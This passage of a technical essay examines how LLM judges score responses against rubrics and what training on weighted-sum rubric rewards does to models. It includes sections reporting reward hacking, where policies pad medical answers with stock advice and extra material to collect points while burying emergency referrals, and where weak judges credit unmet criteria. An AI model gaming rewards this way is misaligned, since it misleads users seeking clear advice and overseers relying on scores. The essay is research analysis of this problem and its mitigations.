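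Noise also explains some of the poor fit. When a program couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, the researchers recorded a tie. This happened to 13–17% of the criterion scores from DeepSeek-R1-32B without reasoning, compared with 0.06% for GPT-4o-mini.

Several further checks would help to separate the explanations:

- **Run the judge again on the same responses.** If the overall verdict often changes, no formula could have predicted it well.
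- **Fit separate weights for each kind of question**, and test them on verdicts that played no part in the fitting. A large improvement would suggest that the judge adapts its weights to the task.
- **Compare the unexplained part of the verdict with people's overall preferences.** If it predicts them, the judge is picking up something that people value. If it instead follows length or the order of the two responses, it is probably bias.

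The last check is the most informative, because people don't follow a list of criteria perfectly either. Hashemi and colleagues found that even people's own answers about separate features of support conversations predicted their satisfaction imperfectly.

A judge could pass that check and still violate its instructions. Feuer and colleagues told their judges to use only the five criteria. If a response is dangerously out of date and none of the criteria covers this, a judge that lowers the overall score for that reason breaks the rules but gives a better verdict. The solution is to add the missing criterion.

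### One prompt or one call per criterion?

Rubric writers can try to make criteria independent. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark of tasks that combine several kinds of thinking, requires rubric items whose scores "do not depend on other items". But careful wording doesn't guarantee that a judge will score each item independently. Developers also differ in how they collect the scores. The judge in *BLUEX v2* (2026), which grades answers to Brazilian university entrance exams, receives all the criteria together and returns a verdict on each. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) calls the judge once for every criterion and has it write a critique before each verdict.

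Separate calls seem to weaken the halo. When Sunkavalli had six cheaper models score each competency in a separate call, the median correlation between the leftover differences fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six models. This was an exploratory test, added after the planned study. Separate calls can't remove the halo completely, because the judge still reads the whole response each time. Contradictory facts lowered the grammar marks GPT-3.5 gave, even though it scored one criterion at a time.

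A weaker halo effect doesn't necessarily bring a judge's scores closer to human scores. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, compared both methods on 5,003 verdicts with human labels, covering chemistry answers, chatbot replies, essays and dialogues. The second and third columns show how much more often, in percentage points, the judge matched the human label when it scored all the criteria together.

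| Judge | Gain from joint scoring | Gain without the ELLIPSE essays | Verdicts that differed between methods | Verdicts that changed when joint scoring was repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +1.5 | −0.5 | 24.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | +1.4 | −0.7 | 11.6% | 7.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | +0.3 | +1.2 | 22.6% | 12.1% |

Joint scoring did slightly better overall, but for Luna and Gemini the advantage came from ELLIPSE, a collection of essays by people learning English. Without those essays, none of the three differences was statistically distinguishable from zero. Gemini's marks on ELLIPSE averaged 0.77 levels below human marks with separate calls and 0.67 below with joint scoring, so some of its gain may have come from giving higher marks rather than from telling the criteria apart better.

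The last two columns show that many verdicts changed when the researchers repeated the same request. They repeated the joint scoring on only a tenth of the responses. Among those, the share of verdicts that changed was 3.5 to 10.3 percentage points higher when they switched methods than when they repeated the request. The method therefore affects individual scores, even though it made little difference to average accuracy. In 2025, Feuer and colleagues similarly found that scoring criteria in isolation changed the scores dramatically but left the ranking of models largely the same.

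Asking another model to check the scores may not reveal a halo, because judges tend to make the same mistakes. Rao and Callison-Burch also tested Jev, a classifier that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers and writes no text. On Jev's most confident errors, 96.0% of the three language models' verdicts repeated its wrong answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if the errors were independent. Some of these "errors" may come from conventions that the human raters followed but the rubric never stated. Either way, a developer needs labels from people, or edits whose effect is known in advance, to check whether the accuracy score measures accuracy.

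Scoring criteria in separate calls costs more than scoring them jointly, but the cost rises less than the number of requests. The responses in this experiment had about five criteria each, so separate scoring took about five times as many requests. At the researchers' prices, the cheapest complete run cost about $1.80 with separate calls and about $1.00 with joint scoring.

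## How can interactions between features be detected?

To find out whether confidence is worth as much in a wrong answer as in a right one, a developer needs overall judgements of responses that combine the features in different ways. The feature scores alone don't show this, even if the judge scores every feature correctly.

### The two-by-two test

The simplest test uses four versions of one response, which differ only in whether the facts are right and whether the tone is confident. People or a reward model then judge each version as a whole. In the earlier confidence table, confidence raises the value of an accurate response from 7 to 10 and lowers that of an inaccurate one from 4 to 1. The interaction is the difference between these two changes:

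$$D=(10-7)-(1-4)=6$$

If the overall value were a sum of separate feature values, $D$ would be zero. $D$ is the same whichever feature comes first. Accuracy adds 9 points to a confident response and 3 to a hedged one, so the gap is again 6.

A developer who changes only confidence could miss this interaction completely. If half the responses are right and half are wrong, the +3 and −3 cancel, so the average alone would suggest that confidence doesn't matter.

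Regression coefficients need careful interpretation for the same reason. *Factorial clinical trials in the presence and absence of plausible statistical interactions* (2026), a review of trials that test several treatments together, reports a stop-smoking trial's results under two codings of the treatments. In our table, if we code hedged and inaccurate as 0 and confident and accurate as 1, the coefficient on confidence is −3, its effect in an inaccurate response. If we use −1 and +1 instead, the coefficient is 0, half the average effect of confidence. The interaction coefficient is 6 under the first coding and 1.5 under the second.

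Judgements are noisy, so the developer has to repeat the test on many prompts and average the results. If each version gets the same number of judgements, the standard error of $D$ is twice the standard error of confidence's average effect. Detecting an interaction therefore takes about four times as many judgements as detecting an average effect of the same size.

### Reversals and differences in size

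Two choices are enough to reveal a reversal like the one in the confidence table, and rescaling the values can't remove it. People choose between the confident and hedged versions when both are accurate, and again when both are inaccurate, without having to score either version.

A difference in size is harder to interpret because it may depend on the scale. In the earlier table of accuracy and warmth, for example, $D$ is 4 when calculated from the original values and 0 from their logarithms.

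Win rates can create an apparent interaction in the same way. Suppose accuracy and warmth each add one point to a response's Bradley-Terry score, and a developer measures how often each version of the response beats the cold, inaccurate one. The cold, inaccurate version would win 50% of the time against itself, a version with only one of these qualities would win 73% of the time, and the version with both would win 88%. Warmth seems to add 23 percentage points to an inaccurate response but only 15 to an accurate one. Converting each win rate $p$ to log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, recovers the scores of 0, 1, 1 and 2, and the interaction disappears.

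### Writing the four versions

A language model can write the versions, but it rarely changes only one thing. When asked to make a reply warmer, it may also lengthen it or fix its spelling. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, developed a way to cancel such side effects when measuring how much one feature changes a reward model's score:

1. Ask a language model to reverse the feature and change nothing else, for example by making a warm reply cold.
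2. Ask it to reverse the feature again in the new text, making the cold reply warm.
3. Compare the rewards of the two rewritten texts, and ignore the original.

If $\text{Re}(y,0)$ is a rewrite of response $y$ without the feature, and $\text{Re}(y,1)$ is a rewrite with it, the effect for a response that started with the feature is

$$\delta=R\bigl(\text{Re}(\text{Re}(y,0),1)\bigr)-R\bigl(\text{Re}(y,0)\bigr)$$

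If the rewriter always fixes typos, both texts are free of them, so the fix doesn't affect $\delta$.

Reber and colleagues tested this on film reviews, using a feature that shouldn't affect the reward, whether the review begins with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel. One such review had a reward of −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to begin with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the reward rose to −5.6. A second rewrite made the review begin with a vowel again, and the reward stayed at −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite makes the vowel appear to lower the reward by two points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect. Across the dataset, the error from using a single rewrite grew as the researchers added more typos, but the estimate from two rewrites stayed near zero.

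They then applied RATE to several leading reward models and found that comparing average rewards for responses with and without a feature had exaggerated the effects of length, complexity and helpfulness, and understated the effect of sentiment. They suggest that much of the apparent preference for long responses may come from other differences between long and short ones.

RATE measures one feature at a time, but a developer could estimate the effect of confidence separately for accurate and inaccurate responses and subtract one from the other. Reber and colleagues report that a feature's effect can differ substantially between responses that originally had it and responses that didn't. A sum with the same weights for every prompt would give both groups the same effect if the rewrites changed the feature by the same amount. However, the reported difference could also come from the prompts,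 so it doesn't identify which features interact.

The method's proof also assumes that the side effects of rewriting add to the reward separately from the feature under study, with no interaction between them. If the feature is warmth, for example, and fixing a typo raises the reward more in a warm reply than in a cold one, the side effects no longer cancel.

Taking a difference of differences cancels any side effect that adds the same amount to both confident versions. Suppose the confident versions are always longer, and the extra length adds 4 points to each. The accurate response then scores 14 with confidence and 7 without, and the inaccurate one scores 5 with confidence and 4 without. $D$ is still 6, but the extra length hides the reversal, because confidence now seems to improve the inaccurate response by a point.

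A side effect in only one of the four versions does change $D$. For example, the rewriter may correct the mistake in a wrong answer while making it sound confident, so somebody needs to check the facts in all four versions.

The judge also has to detect the edits. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small model wrote pairs of responses, one meant to satisfy a rubric and the other to violate it, and a second small model judged them. The judge reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7% of 493 pairs. The writing model may have caused some of these failures, although the researchers checked its responses. If a judge doesn't detect the edits, it gives all four versions similar scores, so a $D$ near zero is not evidence that the features are independent.

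### Tests of reward models and judges

Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, came close to running the confidence test on reward models. They added statements of high confidence (7 to 10 out of 10) or low confidence (0 to 3) to preferred and rejected responses from RewardBench, then compared the two versions of each response. Both models in their main test, ArmoRM and a language model whose own probabilities can serve as rewards, consistently favoured the high-confidence version, whether people had preferred or rejected the response.

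So there was no reversal, though confidence may still have added more to good responses than to bad ones. Checking this would require the average gap in reward, but Leng and colleagues report only how often each version won. Also, a rejected response isn't always inaccurate, and a stated confidence score isn't the same as a confident tone.

More recent experiments usually change one thing at a time. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) used RATE to create pairs that differ in length, structure, jargon, flattery or vagueness, and compared reward models' preferences with people's on each. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) changed one kind of label at a time, such as a description of the supposed author. *DynaCF* (2026) removed formatting, wordiness or tone from the preferred response in each pair and measured how much the reward model's margin changed. It left the rejected response unchanged,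 so its measure can't show whether tone affects the score differently in a worse response. Published experiments that cross two features of a response seem to be rare.

### Estimating interactions from existing preferences

Developers often have thousands of human preferences already, and they can look for interactions in those without writing new responses. They score the features of each response and add product terms to the Bradley-Terry model:

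$$P(A\succ B)=\sigma\Bigl(\sum_i w_i(a_i-b_i)+\sum_{i<j}w_{ij}(a_ia_j-b_ib_j)\Bigr)$$

Here $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the scores of responses A and B on feature $i$, and $w_{ij}$ is the interaction between features $i$ and $j$. The developer fits the model with and without the second sum, then checks which version better predicts preferences not used in the fitting. Extra terms almost always improve the fit to the original data, so a better fit there is weak evidence of interactions.

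Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, looked for interactions in 137,113 votes from Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare two anonymous chatbots. They measured bold text, headers, lists, code blocks and emoji, and added ten product terms, one for each pair of features. None of the ten was significant after correction for multiple tests. Together, the terms improved the fit by more than chance would explain, but they didn't improve accuracy, even on the votes used for fitting.

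This is poor evidence against interactions because the test used the wrong products. As the paper describes them, they multiply the differences between the two responses, $(a_i-b_i)(a_j-b_j)$, instead of multiplying the features within each response and then taking the difference. The table shows the values, before any standardisation, when one response has both bold text and headers and the other has neither.

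| | Product of differences | Difference of products |
|---|---|---|
| A has both, B has neither | 1 | 1 |
| B has both, A has neither | 1 | −1 |

If bold text and headers work especially well together, the response with both should gain, whichever position it is in. The product of differences is 1 in both rows, so its coefficient can only help response A in both cases or hurt it in both. The test therefore can't detect this kind of interaction. (The products in Feuer and colleagues' study of judges are less vulnerable to this problem, because one side of every comparison was a response from the same model, GPT-4.)

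In the same votes, an increase of one standard deviation in vocabulary variety went with 16.5% higher odds of winning among longer answers, but only 4.5% higher odds among shorter ones. Variety may be worth more in a long answer, although the gap could also come from differences in topic or other differences between long and short answers.

In *JudgeProfile*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 21 language models compare 50,013 pairs of responses, both overall and on 87 separate attributes. A weighted sum of the attribute verdicts predicted the overall choices with about 82% accuracy. The rest could be due to noise, missing attributes or interactions, and the researchers acknowledge that they didn't model interactions. For three of four judges, fine-tuning on all the available labels worked better than refitting the attribute weights. The researchers suggest that trade-offs that fixed weights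 can't capture may explain this, but fine-tuning could also have made the judges better at assessing the attributes.

### When features occur together

Zilinskas and colleagues found it hard to separate the effects of individual formatting features. Headers were associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning when they were the only formatting feature in the statistical model, but 9.1% when all five features were included. Interactions are even harder to detect, because detecting them depends on combinations of features that rarely occur.

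Suppose a developer has ratings for 1,000 responses, 250 for each combination of two features. The standard error of the interaction estimate $D$ is about 0.13 times the standard deviation of the noise in a single rating. If 490 of the responses have both features, 490 have neither and only 10 have each feature alone, the standard error rises to about 0.45 times that standard deviation. With this uneven split, the developer would need about 13 times as many responses to match the precision of the even one.

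An interaction between features can't be detected if their combination never occurs in the data, however much data there is. If the confidence data contained no confident mistakes, the developer would know only the values 10, 7 and 4. A sum would fit these perfectly and predict that a confident mistake is worth 7. A model with an interaction would fit them just as well and could predict 1.

Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the combinations themselves. In a *conjoint experiment*, people choose between options whose attributes the researchers vary separately. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) did this with proposals for regulating AI and tested for interactions. In one of its models, there was some evidence that people valued safety aims more when a government was in charge ($p=0.03$), but the effect was small compared with those of the separate attributes. The same design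 would work for responses if the rewrites were good enough.

### Too many pairs

A rubric with twenty criteria has $20\times19/2=190$ pairs that could interact. If no pair interacted, testing each one at the usual 5% level would still produce nine or ten false alarms on average. Running a separate two-by-two test for every pair on 100 prompts would take 76,000 judgements.

With 20 criteria, a *two-additive* model has 210 terms, one for each criterion and one for each pair. Under Grabisch and Labreuche's definition, the value of $D$ for a pair must not depend on the levels of the other features. A developer can check this by repeating the confidence test with safe and unsafe responses. If $D$ is 6 in one case and 2 in the other, the model also needs a term for accuracy, confidence and safety together.

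The *Shapley interaction index* summarises a pair's interaction when $D$ varies. It comes from the theory of cooperative games. With $n$ yes/no criteria, the index for criteria $i$ and $j$ is

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,D_{ij}(S)$$

where $S$ runs over all sets of the other criteria, and $D_{ij}(S)$ is the value of $D$ when the response meets the criteria in $S$ and no others besides $i$ and $j$. The fractions add up to 1, so the index is a weighted average. With three criteria, it is simply the average of $D$ with the third criterion met and unmet. Values of 6 and 2 give an index of 4, but values of 6 and −6 give 0, so an index of zero doesn't mean that the criteria never interact. In a two-additive model, $D$ doesn't vary, and the index equals the coefficient for the pair.

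With twenty criteria, calculating the index exactly means scoring more than a million combinations. A developer can't write a response for each one, but can score them all with a fitted formula or estimate the index from a sample.

Experimenters in other fields face the same problem. *Policy-Aware Design of Large-Scale Factorial Experiments* (2026) notes that classical experiments usually cross no more than four factors. Designs with more factors test only some of the combinations and assume that only a few effects matter (*sparsity*).

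*Cautious Learning of Multiattribute Preferences* (Gilbert, Ouaguenouni and colleagues, 2022) applies the same idea to preferences, keeping only the interaction terms needed to fit the data. In its example, four attributes are worth 1, 2, 3 and 4, but having the first three together subtracts 10. This might describe three kinds of reassurance that are each welcome but too much together. Five terms are enough to describe these preferences, while a model with a term for every attribute, pair and triple needs 14. When equally simple models fit the data but rank a new pair of options differently, the method makes no prediction.

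They tested it only on artificial preferences. Their basic formulation requires the model to reproduce every recorded choice, so a careless answer from a real annotator could look like an interaction.

Knowledge of the task can also narrow the search. A developer who suspects that accuracy changes the value of every other criterion can test the 19 pairs that include accuracy and skip the other 171. This misses any interaction nobody suspected, so it is worth checking afterwards whether the chosen terms improve predictions on new preferences.

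### People's interactions and the reward model's

When people judge the four versions, the test measures any interaction in the preferences that the reward is meant to reflect. Running the same test with a reward model as the judge measures any interaction in the reward, and comparing the two results shows where the model departs from those preferences. In this invented example, each figure is the share of pairs in which the confident version wins.

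| | People | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions accurate | 80% | 80% |
| Both versions inaccurate | 20% | 75% |

In log-odds, $D$ is 2.77 for people and 0.29 for the reward model. The model agrees with people on accurate responses, so all of the disagreement is in the second row, which covers wrong answers. Reducing the reward for confidence everywhere would improve the fit in that row but worsen it in the first. The developer needs to change how the model treats confidence in wrong answers, perhaps by collecting more preferences between pairs of such answers.

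There is evidence of a reversal like this in people, though it comes from research on witnesses. *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007) reports two experiments in which an error damaged a witness's overall credibility more if the witness had been confident about it. The magazine The Psychologist describes one of them, in which people judged two witnesses to a car accident. They found the confident witness more credible until they learned that both witnesses had made a mistake about what they were doing earlier that day, and then they found the unconfident one more credible. MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney later found that credibility depended on whether the witness's confidence was justified, and that neither confidence nor accuracy alone explained it.

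Leng and colleagues found no such reversal in reward models, which suggests a misfit like the one in the table. But their experiment used very different material from the witness studies, so the comparison doesn't establish a misfit. A direct test would show people the same responses and confidence statements that the reward models scored.

Reward models can learn the reversal. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned one to prefer high confidence on preferred responses and low confidence on rejected ones, and it then favoured low confidence on rejected responses from RewardBench. When a reward model doesn't show the reversal, the usual training data is therefore a more likely cause than the model's design. In the witness experiment, people turned against the confident witness only after they learned of the mistake. Annotators who don't notice an error may likewise prefer the confident version in both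 rows, and a reward model trained on their choices would learn to do the same. A developer could check this by running the human test with raters who know which versions are wrong and again with raters who don't.

Comparing people's and models' preferences on one feature at a time can show that they differ, but not whether the difference depends on another feature. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* found that reward models' preferences differed from people's by more than 50% for vagueness and jargon, and by about 15% for structure. It would take another test to learn whether the models overrate jargon in every response or only in poor ones.

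The answer affects what the developer should do. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes a 2025 study in which Bu and colleagues tested two methods that weaken the link between reward and length. Both methods lowered the reward model's overall accuracy and more than doubled its failure rate on prompts where annotators prefer the longer response.

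## What does training on a weighted sum do to a model?

A policy trained on a weighted sum has an incentive to collect easy points. If $p_i$ is the probability that the policy's response meets criterion $i$, and all the weights are positive, the expected reward is

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=\frac{\sum_i w_i\,p_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Raising $p_i$ by 0.1 always adds $0.1\,w_i/\sum_j w_j$ to the expected reward, however hard the criterion is to meet. In the ibuprofen rubric, warning the man about his blood pressure earns 8 of the 20 points. Telling him to ask a pharmacist, which is stock advice that fits almost any medical question, earns 6. Suppose the policy gives the warning 30% of the time and the pharmacist advice 50% of the time. If the same amount of training could raise either the warning to 40% or the advice to 90%, raising the warning would add 0.04 to the expected reward and raising the advice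 would add 0.12.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* makes this argument about a correct decision on emergency care and a reminder to stay hydrated, which can earn equal points. The argument concerns what the reward favours and doesn't prove that training will end there. A response that meets both criteria still scores highest, so the harm comes when training ends before the policy has learned the hard criterion, or when the easy material gets in the way, for example by burying the emergency advice.

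### Judges who prefer the untrained model

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on medical and science questions, using weighted rubrics. They wanted to distinguish cases where the judge credits criteria that a response doesn't meet from cases where the rubric leaves out things that matter. Some runs used a cheap judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a more accurate one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 checked the results.

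With the weaker judge, errors grew during training. In medicine, the whole panel rejected a growing share of the criteria that this judge had newly credited at each checkpoint, rising from 39% to 65% by weight. With the better judge, that share stayed between 15% and 21%.

A better judge didn't fully solve the problem. The panel compared the original model with the medical policy trained using GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. It preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it didn't. On a scale from 1 to 7, training raised completeness from 4.56 to 5.63, but lowered factual correctness from 4.85 to 4.00 and conciseness from 5.71 to 2.80.

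Mahmoud and colleagues suggest that the rubrics left too many failures unspecified. About 90% of the weight went to criteria that reward a response for containing something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and less than 9% went to criteria that check for errors or unwanted content. A rubric's author can list the facts an answer should mention, but can't list every way it could be wrong, padded or irrelevant. During training, the share of criteria that responses met rose from 27.6% to 42.5% for those that reward containing something, and fell from 51.6% to 49.6% for those that check for errors or unwanted content.

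Responses also nearly tripled in length. For a given prompt, checkpoints that met more of the "contains something" criteria made more incorrect claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). The longer responses seem to have had more errors mainly because they made more claims.

HealthBench puts 22.5% of its weight on checking for faults, and the overall rating on it fell by only 0.24 points, compared with 1.02 on the original prompts. That fits the explanation, though the researchers call their evidence correlational. They also instructed judges working without a rubric to score a long list with several mistakes below a shorter, fully accurate response, which may have tilted the comparison towards the original model.

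### Higher coverage, less appropriate answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* reports the same reversal and attributes much of it to the weighted sum. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B with GRPO on medical prompts from RubricHub, a collection of automatically generated rubrics with about 30 criteria each. They ran the main experiments three times.

They then measured two things on HealthBench. *Coverage* is the usual score, based on the criteria for each conversation. *Appropriateness* is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on and the researchers held out from training. One such criterion is that a response states an emergency referral clearly. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a language model, judged both.

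Training the 4B model on the weighted sum raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. In the 8B model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5. Most of the decline happened early in training. In repeat runs of the 4B model, appropriateness fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within the first 50 of 300 steps. A developer who looked only at coverage, the score that papers usually report, would have seen an improvement.

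One user in the benchmark writes only "My baby has a fever." The policy trained on the sum replied with 10,890 characters, and the judge marked the reply as failing both of the physicians' criteria for this case. The first criterion is that a referral to emergency care shouldn't be so wordy or indirect that it distracts the user from seeking care. The second is that the response should ask for the details that decide whether the baby needs emergency care, or cover the likely situations. On average, this policy wrote about four times as much as the untrained model.

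The researchers also looked for the incentive before any training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical prompts and scored them again with the weighted sum:

- Naming a relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points out of 100.
- Adding relevant material that nobody had requested raised it by 22.7, presumably because some of the material met further criteria.
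- Recommending a needless high-risk test changed it by +0.3.
- Deleting the most important recommendation changed it by −0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase did (+1.1).

An answer could therefore lose its key advice, gain the name of one item and still come out ahead.

### Same criteria, different rules

To test whether the sum was responsible, the researchers kept the same criteria but changed how they combined them into a reward. In one version, they sorted the criteria into two to five groups without changing the wording, and told the judge to credit a group only if the response met every criterion in it. In another, the judge gave a single score for the whole list, which is called implicit aggregation.

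The paper's own method, ProRubric, uses the same groups but has a language model rewrite each as a short paragraph ending with a *failure clause*, a condition that makes the group fail whatever else the response contains. Each group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. For a user with neck and abdominal pain after a car accident, ProRubric reduced 32 criteria to four groups: recognising the emergency, possible causes, expected tests and clear communication. The first group fails if, for instance, the response treats the situation as non-urgent.

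The table gives the results for the 4B model.

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, shorter responses | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Weighted sum, different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Groups in the original wording | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Implicit aggregation | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
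| ProRubric with partial credit | 36.3 | 35.1 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

Grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points lost, and implicit aggregation and ProRubric each recovered nearly 11. Tripling the weight of critical criteria and giving no weight to formatting or duplicates recovered nothing. The researchers tried only this one set of weights, but the result suggests that adjusting the weights may not repair a weighted sum.

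Length alone doesn't explain the differences either. Halving the limit on response length made responses 42% shorter and barely changed appropriateness. The shortened responses were still more than twice as long as the untrained model's, so length may do some harm. But ProRubric's responses were even longer and scored almost ten points higher.

The researchers also added a penalty for moving away from the untrained model. The weighted sum with a strong penalty scored 49.3 on appropriateness and 28.4 on coverage, while ProRubric with a weaker penalty scored 48.0 and 30.5. So at similar appropriateness, ProRubric gained 3.9 points of coverage over the untrained model and the weighted sum gained 1.8. I think this comparison is fairer than the one without a penalty, and it makes ProRubric's advantage look smaller.

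Partial credit did about as well as all-or-nothing credit, so requiring every criterion to be met isn't essential. None of the better rules scores each criterion alone and adds the results. They also change the judge's task, because the judge reads several criteria together and returns one verdict. This lets it take context into account, which may explain part of the gain. A cleaner test would keep the separate verdicts that the weighted sum uses and have a program multiply them.

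### Why grouping changes the incentive

Suppose group $k$ carries a share $s_k$ of the total weight, and the response meets each criterion in it independently with probability $p_j$. The response then meets all of them with probability $\prod_j p_j$, so the group contributes $s_k\prod_j p_j$ to the expected reward. The gain from improving criterion $i$ is the slope of this expression:

$$\frac{\partial\,\mathbb{E}[R]}{\partial p_i}=s_k\prod_{j\ne i}p_j$$

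The product is the chance that the response meets the rest of the group, so a criterion pays in proportion to that chance.

In this example, a group of three criteria has half the total weight. The policy meets two of them 90% of the time and the third 20% of the time. The table shows how much the expected reward rises when the chance of meeting one criterion rises by 0.1.

| Criterion improved | Weighted sum (equal weights) | Group |
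|---|---|---|
| One of the easy ones | 0.017 | 0.009 |
| The hard one | 0.017 | 0.041 |

Within a group, improving the hardest criterion raises the expected reward most. But if the policy met two of the three criteria only 20% of the time, raising the rate for one of them by 0.1 would add 0.009 to the expected reward, less than under the weighted sum. This problem is worse in large groups, because a response rarely meets every criterion. In an experiment with all the criteria in one group, every response to a prompt earned the same reward about two thirds of the time, so GRPO had no learning signal.

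The rewards for the edited answers mostly matched the formula's predictions. When the criteria were grouped in their original wording, naming an item changed the reward by −0.3 points instead of +7.3. ProRubric still added 2.2 points for naming an item but subtracted 5.8 for a needless test, probably because its failure clauses cover faults that the original criteria don't mention. However, deleting the key recommendation lowered the reward by only 0.8 points with the original wording and 2.2 with ProRubric. A group that already fails can't lower the reward any further, so grouping discourages leaving out the key advice only in responses that are otherwise good.

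### How far the result extends

Training with any of the grouped or implicit rules in the table made the model's responses less appropriate, probably because the groups' scores are still added together, so extra material can still raise the total. Responses from the model trained with ProRubric averaged 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. Two language models compared these responses without a rubric. DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred ProRubric's in about two thirds of the pairs it decided, while GPT-5.6 Luna preferred the untrained model's in 80%.

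No clinicians judged the answers. On an existing set of physicians' labels, DeepSeek-V4-Pro agreed with physicians almost as well as they agreed with one another (0.62 against 0.65, where 1 is perfect), but the gap was wider on the criteria about complex responses (0.45 against 0.57). The size of the drop in appropriateness also depends on the judge. Doubao-lite, from the same family as the judge used in training, scored appropriateness at 78.0 before training on the sum and 69.8 after, while Luna scored it at 33.7 and 14.4. Like DeepSeek, both scored the sum below grouping and implicit aggregation, though Luna scored the groups in their original wording slightly above ProRubric.

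Results differed for other subjects. The researchers trained separate 4B policies for each subject and used four general criteria for appropriateness, such as answering the main request first and avoiding repetition. The last two columns show how much edits to the untrained model's answers changed the weighted sum.

| Subject | Change in appropriateness, weighted sum | Change in appropriateness, ProRubric | Pay for naming an item | Pay for added material |
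|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | −15.6 | +7.3 | +22.7 |
| Science | −11.2 | −3.7 | −0.8 | +10.8 |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | −0.3 | +2.4 | +17.9 |
| Writing | +16.0 | +24.3 | +1.3 | +18.9 |

Science criteria often require a derivation, so just naming something earns no credit. Appropriateness still fell, apparently because real but unnecessary material earned credit. Changing the rule for combining scores without merging and rewriting the criteria recovered at most 3.2 points in science, while ProRubric recovered 7.5, so the wording of the criteria also mattered there. ProRubric scored lower than the weighted sum (61.1 against 62.9) on ResearchQA, which tests answers to research questions and rewards breadth.

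Writing doesn't fit the theory well. The sum rewarded added material almost as much in writing as in medicine, yet appropriateness rose. The researchers don't explain why. The edits show what a reward favors, but evidently they can't predict in which subjects quality will fall.

### Missing criteria or the wrong rule?

If Mahmoud and colleagues are right that the rubrics leave out important failures, adding a criterion should help even under a weighted sum. The researchers behind ProRubric tried this. They added one criterion to every medical rubric, which asked the response to answer the question, stay within its scope and suit the person asking. Their results make a two-by-two test of the two explanations, with appropriateness as the outcome:

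| | Original criteria | With the added criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 34.2 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 43.1 |

The new criterion added 8.2 points under the sum and 6.3 under ProRubric. The difference is small compared with the variation between training runs, so the new criterion and ProRubric seem to work largely independently. Together they recovered 17.1 of the 28.1 points lost, leaving 11 unexplained.

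Both gains should be discounted somewhat. The added criterion checks nearly the same thing as the physicians' criteria, and it carried between a sixth and a third of the total weight. ProRubric's failure clauses are effectively new criteria. The 8.9-point gain from grouping the criteria in their original wording is a better measure of what the rule contributes.

Because scores are added, a response can make up for a missed decision with easy points. Padding went unpunished because no criterion covered it, and no aggregation rule can penalise a fault that the criteria omit and the judge doesn't consider.

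Judge error is a third cause. The share of the physicians' criteria that Doubao-lite passed and DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed was 27.5% for the untrained model and 44–46% for the models trained on the sum. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies this cause separately by building known biases into the judge. *MetaRubric* uses "vacuous credit" to mean high marks on a criterion when the response contains nothing the criterion requires.

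### Dropping criteria at random

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) keeps the weighted sum but leaves out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. It scores all sixteen responses to a prompt on the same remaining criteria, so their rewards are comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies "well organised" earns points only on the steps that include that criterion.

They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. They then tested the models on HealthBench's hard questions and on ResearchQA, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as a stronger judge. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the 8B model.

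| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best score | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best score | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Without dropout, the medical score peaked around step 240 and then fell, while GPT-4o-mini's score kept rising. Dropout made the later decline smaller but hardly changed the peak medical score. A developer who can check progress with a stronger judge might get most of the benefit by stopping at the peak.

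Random dropping changes the reward's variability more than its average. If each criterion drops out with probability $f$, a response's lead over its group shrinks on average by the factor $1-f$, which GRPO cancels when it standardises the rewards. The variance of the lead is

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

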